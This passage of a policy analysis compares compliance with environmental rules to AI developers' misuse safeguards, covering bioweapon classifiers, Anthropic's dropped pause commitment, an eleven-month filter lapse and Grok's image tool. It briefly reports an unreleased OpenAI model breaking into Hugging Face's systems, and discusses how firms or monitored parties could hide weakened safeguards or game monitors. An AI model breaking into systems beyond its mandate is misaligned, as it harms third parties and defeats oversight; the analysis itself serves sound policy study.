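Company policy is the most likely explanation. Anthropic had committed to stronger protections for models that might help someone build a biological weapon, and once it had decided to run classifiers on its own traffic, making them cheaper saved money. It was also short of computing power and had customers who disliked false positives. It may also have expected a law. A self-imposed rule can evidently stimulate innovation as a law does, but the company can repeal it at any time.

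Porter and van der Linde distinguish innovations that only make pollution cheaper to deal with from those that also improve the product or how it is made. Only the second kind can make complying with a rule profitable. The new classifiers are mainly the first kind. They cost less and block fewer harmless requests than the old ones, but a customer would still notice no improvement over having no classifier.

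The narrow version suggests how a law could help or hinder this kind of progress. Anthropic replaced its large classifier with a probe that passes on only suspicious exchanges, and the new system was harder to break. A law that limited how often attackers could get dangerous answers would have allowed this change, but one that required a separate model to read every exchange would have prohibited it.

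Jaffe and Palmer cite an argument that firms may hold back cheaper pollution controls if they expect regulators to respond by tightening the standard. An AI firm that showed it could screen for biological weapons at 1% of inference cost might similarly expect regulators to demand that it screen for several other dangers.

### Do safeguards earn money?

The main reason to believe the strong version is that pollution is often wasted material, which isn't true of dangerous questions. At best, a classifier saves the computing that the blocked answer would have used. If it blocks one query in 2,000, it saves about 0.05% of inference cost, a sixteenth of the estimated cost of even the newer probe system. Any larger benefit would have to come from customers, insurers, recruits or fewer incidents.

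**Customers.** Businesses will pay for some safeguards. A bank, for example, wants a chatbot that doesn't leak account details. A bioweapon classifier protects strangers, so the bank gains little from it beyond a supplier with a good name. What evidence there is on customers' reactions points the other way. Rivals have used the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to win business from it, and Anthropic put a $200 million contract at risk when it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop restrictions on how the military could use its models. (Those were limits on use rather than bioweapon filters.)

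Weak safeguards can be expensive. Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, agreed to settle lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had contributed to young people's suicides, and it announced new safety features only after families had sued. But such harms are much more frequent than biological attacks. The firm in the first section spent $20 million a year on its classifier and could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. To pay for itself by preventing an attack that would bankrupt the firm, the classifier would have to lower the yearly chance of such an attack by at least 1 in 500. A probe system costing 0.8% of inference would have to lower it by only about 1 in 3,000.

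With the 1-in-10,000 risk assumed there, the classifier is worth $1 million a year to the firm. An insurer that priced the risk correctly would offer a discount of about the same size. That wouldn't cover the cost of either system, although cheaper classifiers bring the strong version closer to being true.

Hiring is the most plausible way for a safeguard to pay for itself. On the high estimate, the probe system would have cost Anthropic about $150 million a year at its early 2026 rate. If a developer of that size employed 3,000 people at an average cost of $1 million a year, and its reputation for safety let it hire the same people for 5% less, it would save the full cost of the probe. These staffing figures are invented, and a reputation depends on much more than one classifier. A firm that quietly weakened its classifier would also keep the benefit until its staff found out, though they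 would probably notice before anyone outside did.

Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models until their safeguards were ready, so in one sense all the revenue the models later brought in can be credited to the safeguards. But this is true only because Anthropic had refused to sell the models without them. A firm with no such policy could have sold the models earlier. As with 3M's control equipment, the gain depends on a rule already being in place.

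### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped that these benefits would push the whole industry towards better safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt published safety methods. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices. Published risk analyses help the public hold companies to account.

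Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is believable, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check his account, and he has an obvious interest in showing that Anthropic makes its rivals safer.

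Classifiers are a partial test of whether safeguards spread without a law. Anthropic published its method in January 2025, and by October OpenAI had described a similar system, which it may have copied or developed independently. But a year after Anthropic's publication, according to Amodei, some rivals still did not run such classifiers. DNA screening also spread without a law but never reached every supplier.

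Critics of relying on commercial incentives answer that customers mostly pay for products that improve their own lives, so competition rewards speed and convenience more than safety. They also point to OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit committed to safety, later created a for-profit subsidiary, and lost roughly half of its safety researchers in 2024. Those departures should have been a strong signal if recruits are as influential as Amodei believes. They may have been, since OpenAI reported in 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of computing in some launches. It is hard to say which side this supports without knowing how much computing OpenAI would have used for safety otherwise.

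Amodei concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it leads the field, and that its leading makes the whole field move faster. Everyone then has less time to prepare safeguards, which may offset part of any gain in safety.

Pressure from recruits also works only on companies that want to hire them. A researcher who turns down OpenAI for Anthropic may influence OpenAI's decision about a safeguard, but has no such influence over a small company that hosts someone else's open-weight model and competes on price.

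## Which rules kept firms complying?

Firms have obeyed expensive rules when outsiders could easily see a violation and the penalty was much larger than the saving, but they have broken cheaper rules when they could hide the violation or choose their own inspector. In the clearest example, oil tanker owners mostly obeyed an expensive rule in a treaty but obeyed a cheap rule in the same treaty far less often.

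### Oil tankers

An empty tanker needs extra weight, called ballast, to stay stable. Until the 1950s, captains who had delivered their oil filled some of the cargo tanks with seawater and washed out the rest, then discharged the oily mixture before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that about 0.4% of the cargo clung to the tanks, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Tankers were discharging a million tons or more of oil a year.

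The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships limited oil discharges and required equipment to reduce them. Captains could discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile in the open sea and no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity on any voyage. For an average tanker, the voyage limit was less than 7 tons, so the captain had to keep more than 98% of the leftover oil on board. Large tankers built after 1979 had to have separate ballast tanks, so that the seawater never touched the oil. Older ones could instead install a system that washed the cargo tanks with crude oil.

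| | Discharge limits | Separate ballast tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost per ship | None required | $5 million |
| Effect on the cost of each voyage | Saves up to $17,000 of oil | Adds $1,500 |
| Where inspectors could find a violation | At sea, or in oil-exporting ports | During construction, or in any port |
| Possible consequence | Prosecution, in some cases only by the ship's home country | Prosecution or detention by the country that found it |

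A tanker's ballast tanks would cost $26,500 per voyage if it made ten voyages a year for 20 years. Despite this cost, Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the rule requiring these tanks than with the discharge limits, though both applied to the same countries over the same years.

Captains broke a rule that could save $17,000 a voyage, probably because many tankers belonged to independent owners who were carrying someone else's oil. Much of the saving probably went to the company that owned the cargo, while the tanker's crew did the extra work. Oil companies supported the limit for each voyage because it forced independent owners to stop dumping oil overboard.

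A captain could break the discharge limits on any voyage, at night and far from land. An owner decided whether to comply with the ballast tank rule only once, when ordering the ship, and couldn't hide the decision. The shipyard would know, and so would the classification society, a private body that certifies ships as sound. Insurers rely on those certificates, and any port could inspect the ship and refuse to let it leave. Mitchell attributes the compliance to this visibility, credible penalties, and the use of existing inspection systems.

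The tanks also prevented violations instead of just deterring them, because a captain with clean ballast had no oily water to discharge. An owner who has paid for the tanks saves almost nothing by leaving them empty, but an AI firm that leaves its classifier idle frees computing power, just as Chinese power stations saved limestone and electricity by leaving their scrubbers idle. A law that only required AI firms to own a classifier would therefore achieve much less than the tanker rule did.

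### Sulphur permits

The American Acid Rain Program made power companies pay for their sulphur dioxide emissions, whatever equipment they had. From 1995 it capped the total from coal-fired power stations and, like the EU's carbon market, made companies cover each year's emissions with tradable permits.

A company that emitted more than its permits covered owed EPA $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, and had to pay without waiting for a demand. Under EPA's *Part 77—Excess Emissions* (1993), it also lost permits to offset the excess. If a plant was 1,000 tons over when permits cost $200 each, a typical early price, it would have owed $2 million before inflation adjustment, while permits to cover the excess would have cost $200,000.

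| | Buys permits | Doesn't buy permits, and is caught |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | $200,000 | $200,000 (deducted later) |
| Penalty, before inflation | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $2,200,000 |

Cheating would pay only if the chance of getting caught was below 9%, or below 23% if permits cost as much as the $600 some analysts had forecast. Inflation has since raised the penalty to about $5,200 a ton for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025).

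The chance of getting caught was close to 100%. Monitors measured sulphur dioxide continuously, companies reported the results electronically every quarter, and EPA's computers compared each company's figures with those of other companies and with outside data. *Next Generation Compliance* (Giles, 2022) describes a less obvious rule, which required a plant whose monitor failed to assume that it was emitting more than it probably was. A plant that normally emitted 100 tons a day but had to report 150 for ten days would need 500 extra permits, which would cost $100,000 at $200 each. Under many other rules, a broken monitor would instead have hidden a violation.

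Giles, who led enforcement at EPA from 2009 to 2017, reports that compliance was over 99% and that EPA rarely had to take anyone to court. In 2022, according to EPA, every facility in the programme held enough permits. A plant could comply without running a scrubber, because its owner could burn cleaner coal or buy permits from someone else. Still, by 2008 the plants in the programme emitted 52% less sulphur dioxide than in 1990, according to EPA (2015).

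The same industry behaved very differently under another air-pollution rule. Congress had exempted old power stations from the strict standards for new ones until their owners modified them. The companies initially decided whether a project was a modification or routine maintenance, and they had an incentive to call it maintenance because that kept the exemption. Giles reports that more than 70% of the largest coal-power companies were in serious and continuing violation.

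Giles concludes that compliance depends on how the government writes a rule, not on how law-abiding the companies are. The comparison supports this, but less clearly than the tanker rules do, because fitting modern controls to an old plant presumably cost far more than buying permits. The companies therefore had more to gain by breaking the rule on modifications.

California's permit market, RECLAIM, is better evidence that the details of the rules matter. It also had continuous monitors and harsh assumptions about missing data, but no automatic penalties. The businesses it covered varied more than power stations, so the state couldn't calculate all their emissions in the same way. Officials ended up auditing every facility every year and pursuing violators one by one, and some cases lasted well into the next compliance period.

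### When silence is cheaper

American drinking-water rules treated missing data more leniently than bad data, the opposite of the sulphur programme. Giles describes a 1989 rule that large water suppliers broke if more than 5% of their samples in a month tested positive for coliform bacteria, a warning sign of contamination. A supplier that broke this limit had to tell the public within 14 days, but one that failed to report any results could wait until its annual notice to customers to disclose this. Between 1997 and 2003, states told EPA about more than 31,000 failures to monitor or report each year.

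Suppliers could also dilute a bad result by taking more samples. A supplier with three positive samples out of 50 was over the limit, at 6%, but 15 more clean samples would bring its rate down to 4.6%, under the limit. By one study's estimate, extra sampling had hidden almost a third of violations in Massachusetts. An AI developer could do the same if it could choose how many of its safeguard tests to count.

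### Who does the checking

In 2014 the South Korean ferry Sewol sank with more than twice its permitted cargo, and over 300 people died. The inspectors worked for a group funded by shipping companies. They didn't know the ship's cargo limit and judged its load by how low it sat in the water. The crew could hide extra cargo by carrying less ballast, which made the ship less stable, so the check added to the danger.

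The ferry is also a rare case where the cost of compliance alone probably made violations inevitable. Giles cites reports that the company made almost $3 million from illegal cargo, but the ferry still lost about $750,000 in the year before it sank. It could not have made money within the cargo limit. The cost of classifiers doesn't put the leading AI developers anywhere near that position, though a small company that hosts open-weight models on a thin margin might be closer.

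An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when firms no longer choose their own auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Highly polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. A factory could shop around for a lenient auditor, and audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements. The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

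| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A lottery |
| Who paid, and roughly how much | The factory, $480 | A central fund, $900 |
| Readings that independent engineers re-checked to keep auditors honest | None | 20% |
| Pay linked to accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The usual audits failed to report most violations. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but independent engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

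Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors. Because the experiment introduced the changes together, it can't isolate the effect of each one. But readings in the reformed group jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

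Factories under the reformed system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Factories slightly over the limit faced lighter penalties, even if they were audited honestly.

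Assigning inspectors from outside doesn't help if the firm can reward them in some other way. In China, the central government assigned outside companies to run cities' air-quality monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* finds that cities then gave other contracts to the companies assigned to them, and that recorded pollution fell around the time they signed. This happened under officials young enough to be promoted, but not under those aged 58 and older. A safeguard evaluator who also hoped to sell consulting to the developer would face a similar temptation.

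### Gaps in monitoring

Even an accurate monitor can understate pollution if polluters know when it will run. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of US monitors for airborne particles ran only one day in six, on dates the EPA published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to examine pollution on the other days.

Particle pollution near monitors that ran one day in six was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap rose to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, which is when a low reading was most valuable. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor shut down for good. Local governments may have helped arrange the cleaner days. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less.

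Running a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. Daily monitoring at all of the roughly 600 sites that ran monitors part-time would have cost about $12 million a year more, a tiny fraction of the cost of the pollution controls that the monitors were meant to help enforce.

Some monitors may also have shut down when they were most needed. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that appeared to shut down strategically. The sulphur programme's assumption about missing data would have made such shutdowns expensive.

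### What one fine can do

Monitoring deters nobody if detected violations have no consequences. Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported their own water pollution every month, and just over 2% were in violation in an average month.

One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. In a state with 20 mills, that would be a drop from about five monthly violations a year to fewer than two. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill.

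The explanation is that mills didn't know how tough their regulator was. Suppose a mill could save $10,000 by breaking its limit and thought it had a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine. Its expected penalty would be $5,000, so breaking the limit would be cheaper than complying. If a neighbour's fine convinced it that the chance was 15%, the expected penalty would rise to $15,000 and complying would be cheaper. In the inequality from the first section, a single fine raises p for every firm that hears about it. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal warnings and orders without fines, and found that an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine.

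Because the mills measured their own pollution, fines might have led them to hide violations instead of preventing them. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported differently when an inspector was present and found no sign that they did. Employees could also go to prison for false reporting, whereas the company paid the fines for pollution. The few companies that develop leading AI models would presumably hear about one another's fines even faster than the mills did.

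### Rules across borders

A national regulator can't fine a company that operates entirely abroad. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, dealt with this problem through trade restrictions. Its members agreed to phase out CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. The treaty also banned members from trading CFCs with non-members and restricted trade in products that contained them, which made it harder for a country that stayed out to win business by continuing to make the gases.

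Because of the trade ban, a country that stayed out lost more customers and suppliers each time another country joined. In the first section's example, a firm that drops its safeguard alone wins customers from its rival. The ban reversed this, making g negative for a country that defected. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Joining the treaty didn't guarantee that every factory obeyed. Countries had agreed to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, but atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that emissions had been rising for several years. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers were using the gas because it was cheaper than legal substitutes. The Chinese government cracked down, and global emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The timing suggests that detection ended the violations, although it came years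 after they began.

CFC-11 mixes into the air and lasts for decades, so scientists could detect illegal production without entering a factory or getting China's permission. A model running without safeguards leaves no similar trace. Customs officers also can't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model, so a trade ban would work better against companies that sell access to their models than against free downloads.

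### What the successes share

Rules worked best when a violation was hard to hide, the penalty was larger than the saving, and someone independent of the firm checked its compliance. Each of the weaker cases lacked at least one of these conditions.

| Rule | Violation hard to hide? | Penalty larger than the saving? | Independent check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers: ballast tanks | Yes | Yes, the ship could lose its income | Yes | High compliance |
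| Tankers: discharge limits | No | Only if caught | Rarely | Much lower compliance |
| Sulphur permits | Yes | Yes, about ten times | Yes, EPA checked the data | Over 99% compliance |
| Coliform in drinking water | No | No, silence was cheaper | Little | Many hidden violations |
| Gujarat: usual audits | No | For the worst polluters | No | 29% false readings |
| Gujarat: reformed audits | Harder than before | For the worst polluters | Yes | 5% false readings, but few more factories within the limit |
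| CFC-11 | Only for a few years | Not until detection | Yes, from the air | Emissions fell after detection |

A rule also has to be hard to get around. Shipowners couldn't avoid the tank rule by choosing a different port, because any port could detain the ship. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost access to its members' markets. But the coal-power companies could easily avoid the rule on modifications by calling their projects maintenance.

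These rules may have worked partly because governments introduced them where compliance was already fairly easy. Power stations were large and similar, and each had a chimney where a monitor could be fitted. Giles points out that railway deregulation had also made low-sulphur coal cheaper. Chemical companies were developing CFC substitutes they could sell. Mitchell later argued that case studies can't convincingly show which environmental agreements worked better than others.

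Most shipping countries opposed the ballast tank rule, though, and accepted it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, explains that the United States had replaced Britain as the leading advocate of stricter rules. It had more power to influence other countries and could learn from more than 15 years of failed policies. American pressure helps explain why the tank rule existed, but not why compliance with the discharge limits in the same treaty was so much worse.

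The Gujarat experiment deals with the selection problem best, because the factories that got the reformed audits were chosen by lottery. But it tested only one part of a regulatory system, in a state whose regulator was willing to participate.

Governments may be able to write rules this effective only where there is something definite to measure, and that kind of selection is harder to rule out. Inspectors could see a ballast tank, and instruments could measure sulphur dioxide emissions by the ton or detect CFC-11 in the air. An outsider can test whether a classifier blocks a known dangerous request, but can't easily tell whether it would block one that nobody has thought of yet.

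## Have AI firms weakened safeguards, and was cost the reason?

AI firms have weakened some of their safety commitments since 2025, and one ran its models without bioweapon filters for about 50,000 people. Computing cost doesn't seem to have been the reason in any of the five cases below. Competition and customer complaints explain more, and the longest lapse was an accident.

| Case | What happened | Most likely reason |
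|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if its protections fell behind | Fear of losing ground to rivals |
| OpenAI's safety framework, April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to lower safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them | Rivals' weaker safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5's biology filter, August 2026 | Anthropic cut blocks by about 85% | Customers' complaints about false positives |
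| Anthropic's contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | Bioweapon filters were off | Failure of oversight |
| Grok's image tool, early 2026 | xAI let users make sexualised images of real people | A permissive product and weak oversight |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the protections the company plans to provide whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

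Anthropic mainly argued that a careful company that paused by itself could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

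In its February announcement, Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to provide the old policy's strongest protections at any price. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

When Anthropic reconsidered what it could sustain alone, it gave up the pause but kept its bioweapon filters. It wrote that it had introduced its current protections alone and at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It also promised to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, whatever its rivals did.

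This makes sense because a week's delay could cost Anthropic more than running its classifiers for six months, and a pause could last much longer than a week.

Anthropic's promise to keep the classifiers is no more binding than its promise to pause was. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic can change the policy with its board's approval as long as it publishes the new version, and it had published three more versions by the end of May.

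### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pause with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
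| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is also when a pause would cost the most. Cost appears explicitly in the last row, where Anthropic doesn't promise to copy a protection that would cost it much more than it cost the competitor. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell which situation it is in.

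OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival and publish information to support that claim.

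OpenAI would behave like Firm B from the first section, which keeps its safeguard only as long as Firm A does. This is a reasonable position, because a filter prevents less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But every other developer could make the same argument, so one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 20%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. If attackers had already moved to the rival's model, OpenAI could argue that overall risk had barely changed. A sufficiently dangerous open-weight model might also trigger the clause, because it would run without its developer's classifiers.

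Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but adopting it did not switch off any filter. OpenAI has also devoted as much as 16% of computing to safety reasoning in some launches, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to save money on safeguards.

Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models and the evidence about their safeguards. If a rival's safeguards are weak, the group could therefore accept a weaker safeguard from the start, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce. These rules may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

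### A more accurate filter or a weaker one?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, the model's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to an older, less capable Claude model. Anthropic warned at the launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

The safeguards blocked many benchmark questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. Anthropic's probe system had refused only 0.05% of ordinary queries at the start of the year, although benchmarks contain far more science than ordinary traffic.

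In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85% in its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), people could now get help with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical work. The model still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

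An 85% fall in blocks could mean that the filter became more accurate or weaker. Suppose it originally blocked 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous.

| | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| After a gain in accuracy | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| After a loss of protection | 145 | 5 | 150 |

The total falls by 85% either way. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests the new filter misses. Anthropic gives no figure for this in its announcement and says only that it verified that the filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

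The change probably mostly made the classifier more accurate. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate allowed from blocked topics, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and trained the classifier on new examples. Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, calls it a rewrite rather than a removal. But Anthropic also gave up part of a deliberate safety margin. It had been blocking some requests that were very likely harmless in case a few of them were not, so allowing some of these requests may have reduced protection.

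Computing cost can't explain the change, because the classifier still has to process the same questions. Fallbacks went to a less capable model, which is presumably cheaper to run, so having fewer of them may have raised Anthropic's computing bill. False positives are a much better explanation. Constantin reports that the blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

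Anthropic could have avoided most of these complaints from biologists by waiting until it had a better filter, but it estimated that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It went ahead with the filter it had, which suggests that it considered delay worse than false positives.

Anthropic has not loosened its biology filters on every model since then. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question about saponin that Opus 5 had answered. The company also has a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards, so it can serve some customers it would otherwise lose and leave the filter unchanged for everyone else.

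### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse a week after the Fable change. From May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

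The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from logging the traffic for review. Many of the outside vendors that had vetted the contractors couldn't have screened out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker, and Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

Anthropic later had one of its models check everything the contractors and its own staff had typed on the affected systems. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing.

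Leaving the filters off saved very little money. Anthropic's January 2025 classifiers used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost 80 cents per million input tokens. At that price, checking an average exchange from the company's 2025 sample would have cost about 1.6 cents, and checking 133 million of them about $2.1 million, which is less than 0.05% of Anthropic's estimated revenue for 2025. The contractors' exchanges may have been longer or shorter than average. There is also no sign that anyone at Anthropic left the filters off to save money, and the company seems not to have noticed that they were off.

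Anthropic's main worry is that it has other gaps like this one, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right worry. He points out that Anthropic's mistakes often last a long time and affect a great many conversations. A routine test that sent dangerous requests through every route into the model probably would have prevented this gap, but cheaper classifiers would not have.

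### Grok's image tool

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Many of the images appeared publicly on X, Musk's social network. xAI restricted the tool after a public outcry and pressure from regulators in several countries.

Saving on computing is an unlikely motive, because refusing to make an image takes less computing than making one. xAI had promoted a "spicy" mode for adult content, so permissiveness was part of the product. The gain from permissiveness is therefore g, not s, in the inequality from the first section. Oversight also seems to have been weak. Mowshowitz recalls Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety.

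xAI appears never to have installed an adequate safeguard, rather than to have removed one. Its failure came to light quickly because the images were public and the people in them could complain. A missing bioweapon filter produces no such evidence until someone carries out an attack.

### What an outside review found

A review published in July 2026 found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The review was probably the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which came out the same week from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks.

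Seven independent experts graded nine companies for that index. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic ranked first overall and in five of the six areas, although the experts criticised its military work. Krishan lists industry failings including reversed bans on military use, abandoned red lines and poor marks for preparing for threats to human survival.

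These are mostly changes in what companies promise or permit, so they don't show that anyone weakened a misuse filter. The experts could also judge only what they knew, and they ranked Anthropic first about five weeks before it disclosed that its filters had been off for 50,000 people.

Grades also can't show why a company changed its policy. Max Tegmark, who founded the institute, blames competition. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that they created the race by resisting regulation for years. Tegmark has long campaigned for such regulation, but Anthropic gave much the same explanation for dropping its pause commitment.

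### Safeguards that firms added

Over the same period, firms also added safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI were running classifiers by October 2025, and Anthropic later launched Fable 5 with classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that some other companies had introduced similar bioweapon classifiers. It didn't name them, but they probably include developers other than OpenAI.

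OpenAI went furthest in August 2026, when it paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during development, which works in stages, like Anthropic's probe system.

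OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covered. That is about four times the 5% that worried Amodei, although the monitoring covers only some of OpenAI's computing. A 5% cost is therefore not too much for a leading firm that takes a danger seriously.

However, this monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model, not by customers. When a company's own model breaks into another business, the company is clearly to blame, and it might be the model's next target. OpenAI bears much more of that risk than of the risk of a biological attack by a customer, so its willingness to pay 20% here doesn't mean it would pay as much for a bioweapon filter.

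### How a removal could go unnoticed

No firm in these cases is confirmed to have removed a misuse filter to save money. But a firm that did this would have no reason to announce it, and outsiders could easily miss it. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Claude's bioweapon classifiers were off only for contractors, and Anthropic took 11 months to find out. Someone who tested Claude from an ordinary customer account during that time would have found the classifiers working.

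A firm could also give a true but incomplete reason for weakening a safeguard. In a two-stage system, making the first stage less sensitive sends fewer conversations to the expensive second stage. This change saves computing and reduces false positives, so the firm could truthfully announce that it was blocking fewer harmless questions. Outsiders who didn't know how many dangerous requests now got through would have trouble telling this from an improvement.

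Outsiders know mostly what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to include noteworthy changes in its protections. Mowshowitz thought the August report revealed a lot that Anthropic could have kept private. Anthropic appears in three of the five cases here partly because it publishes so much, and a company that published less would look better regardless of how well its filters worked.

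### Agreeing to slow down

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four large AI companies endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published an essay that morning calling for a slowdown, and that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed with him by the evening.

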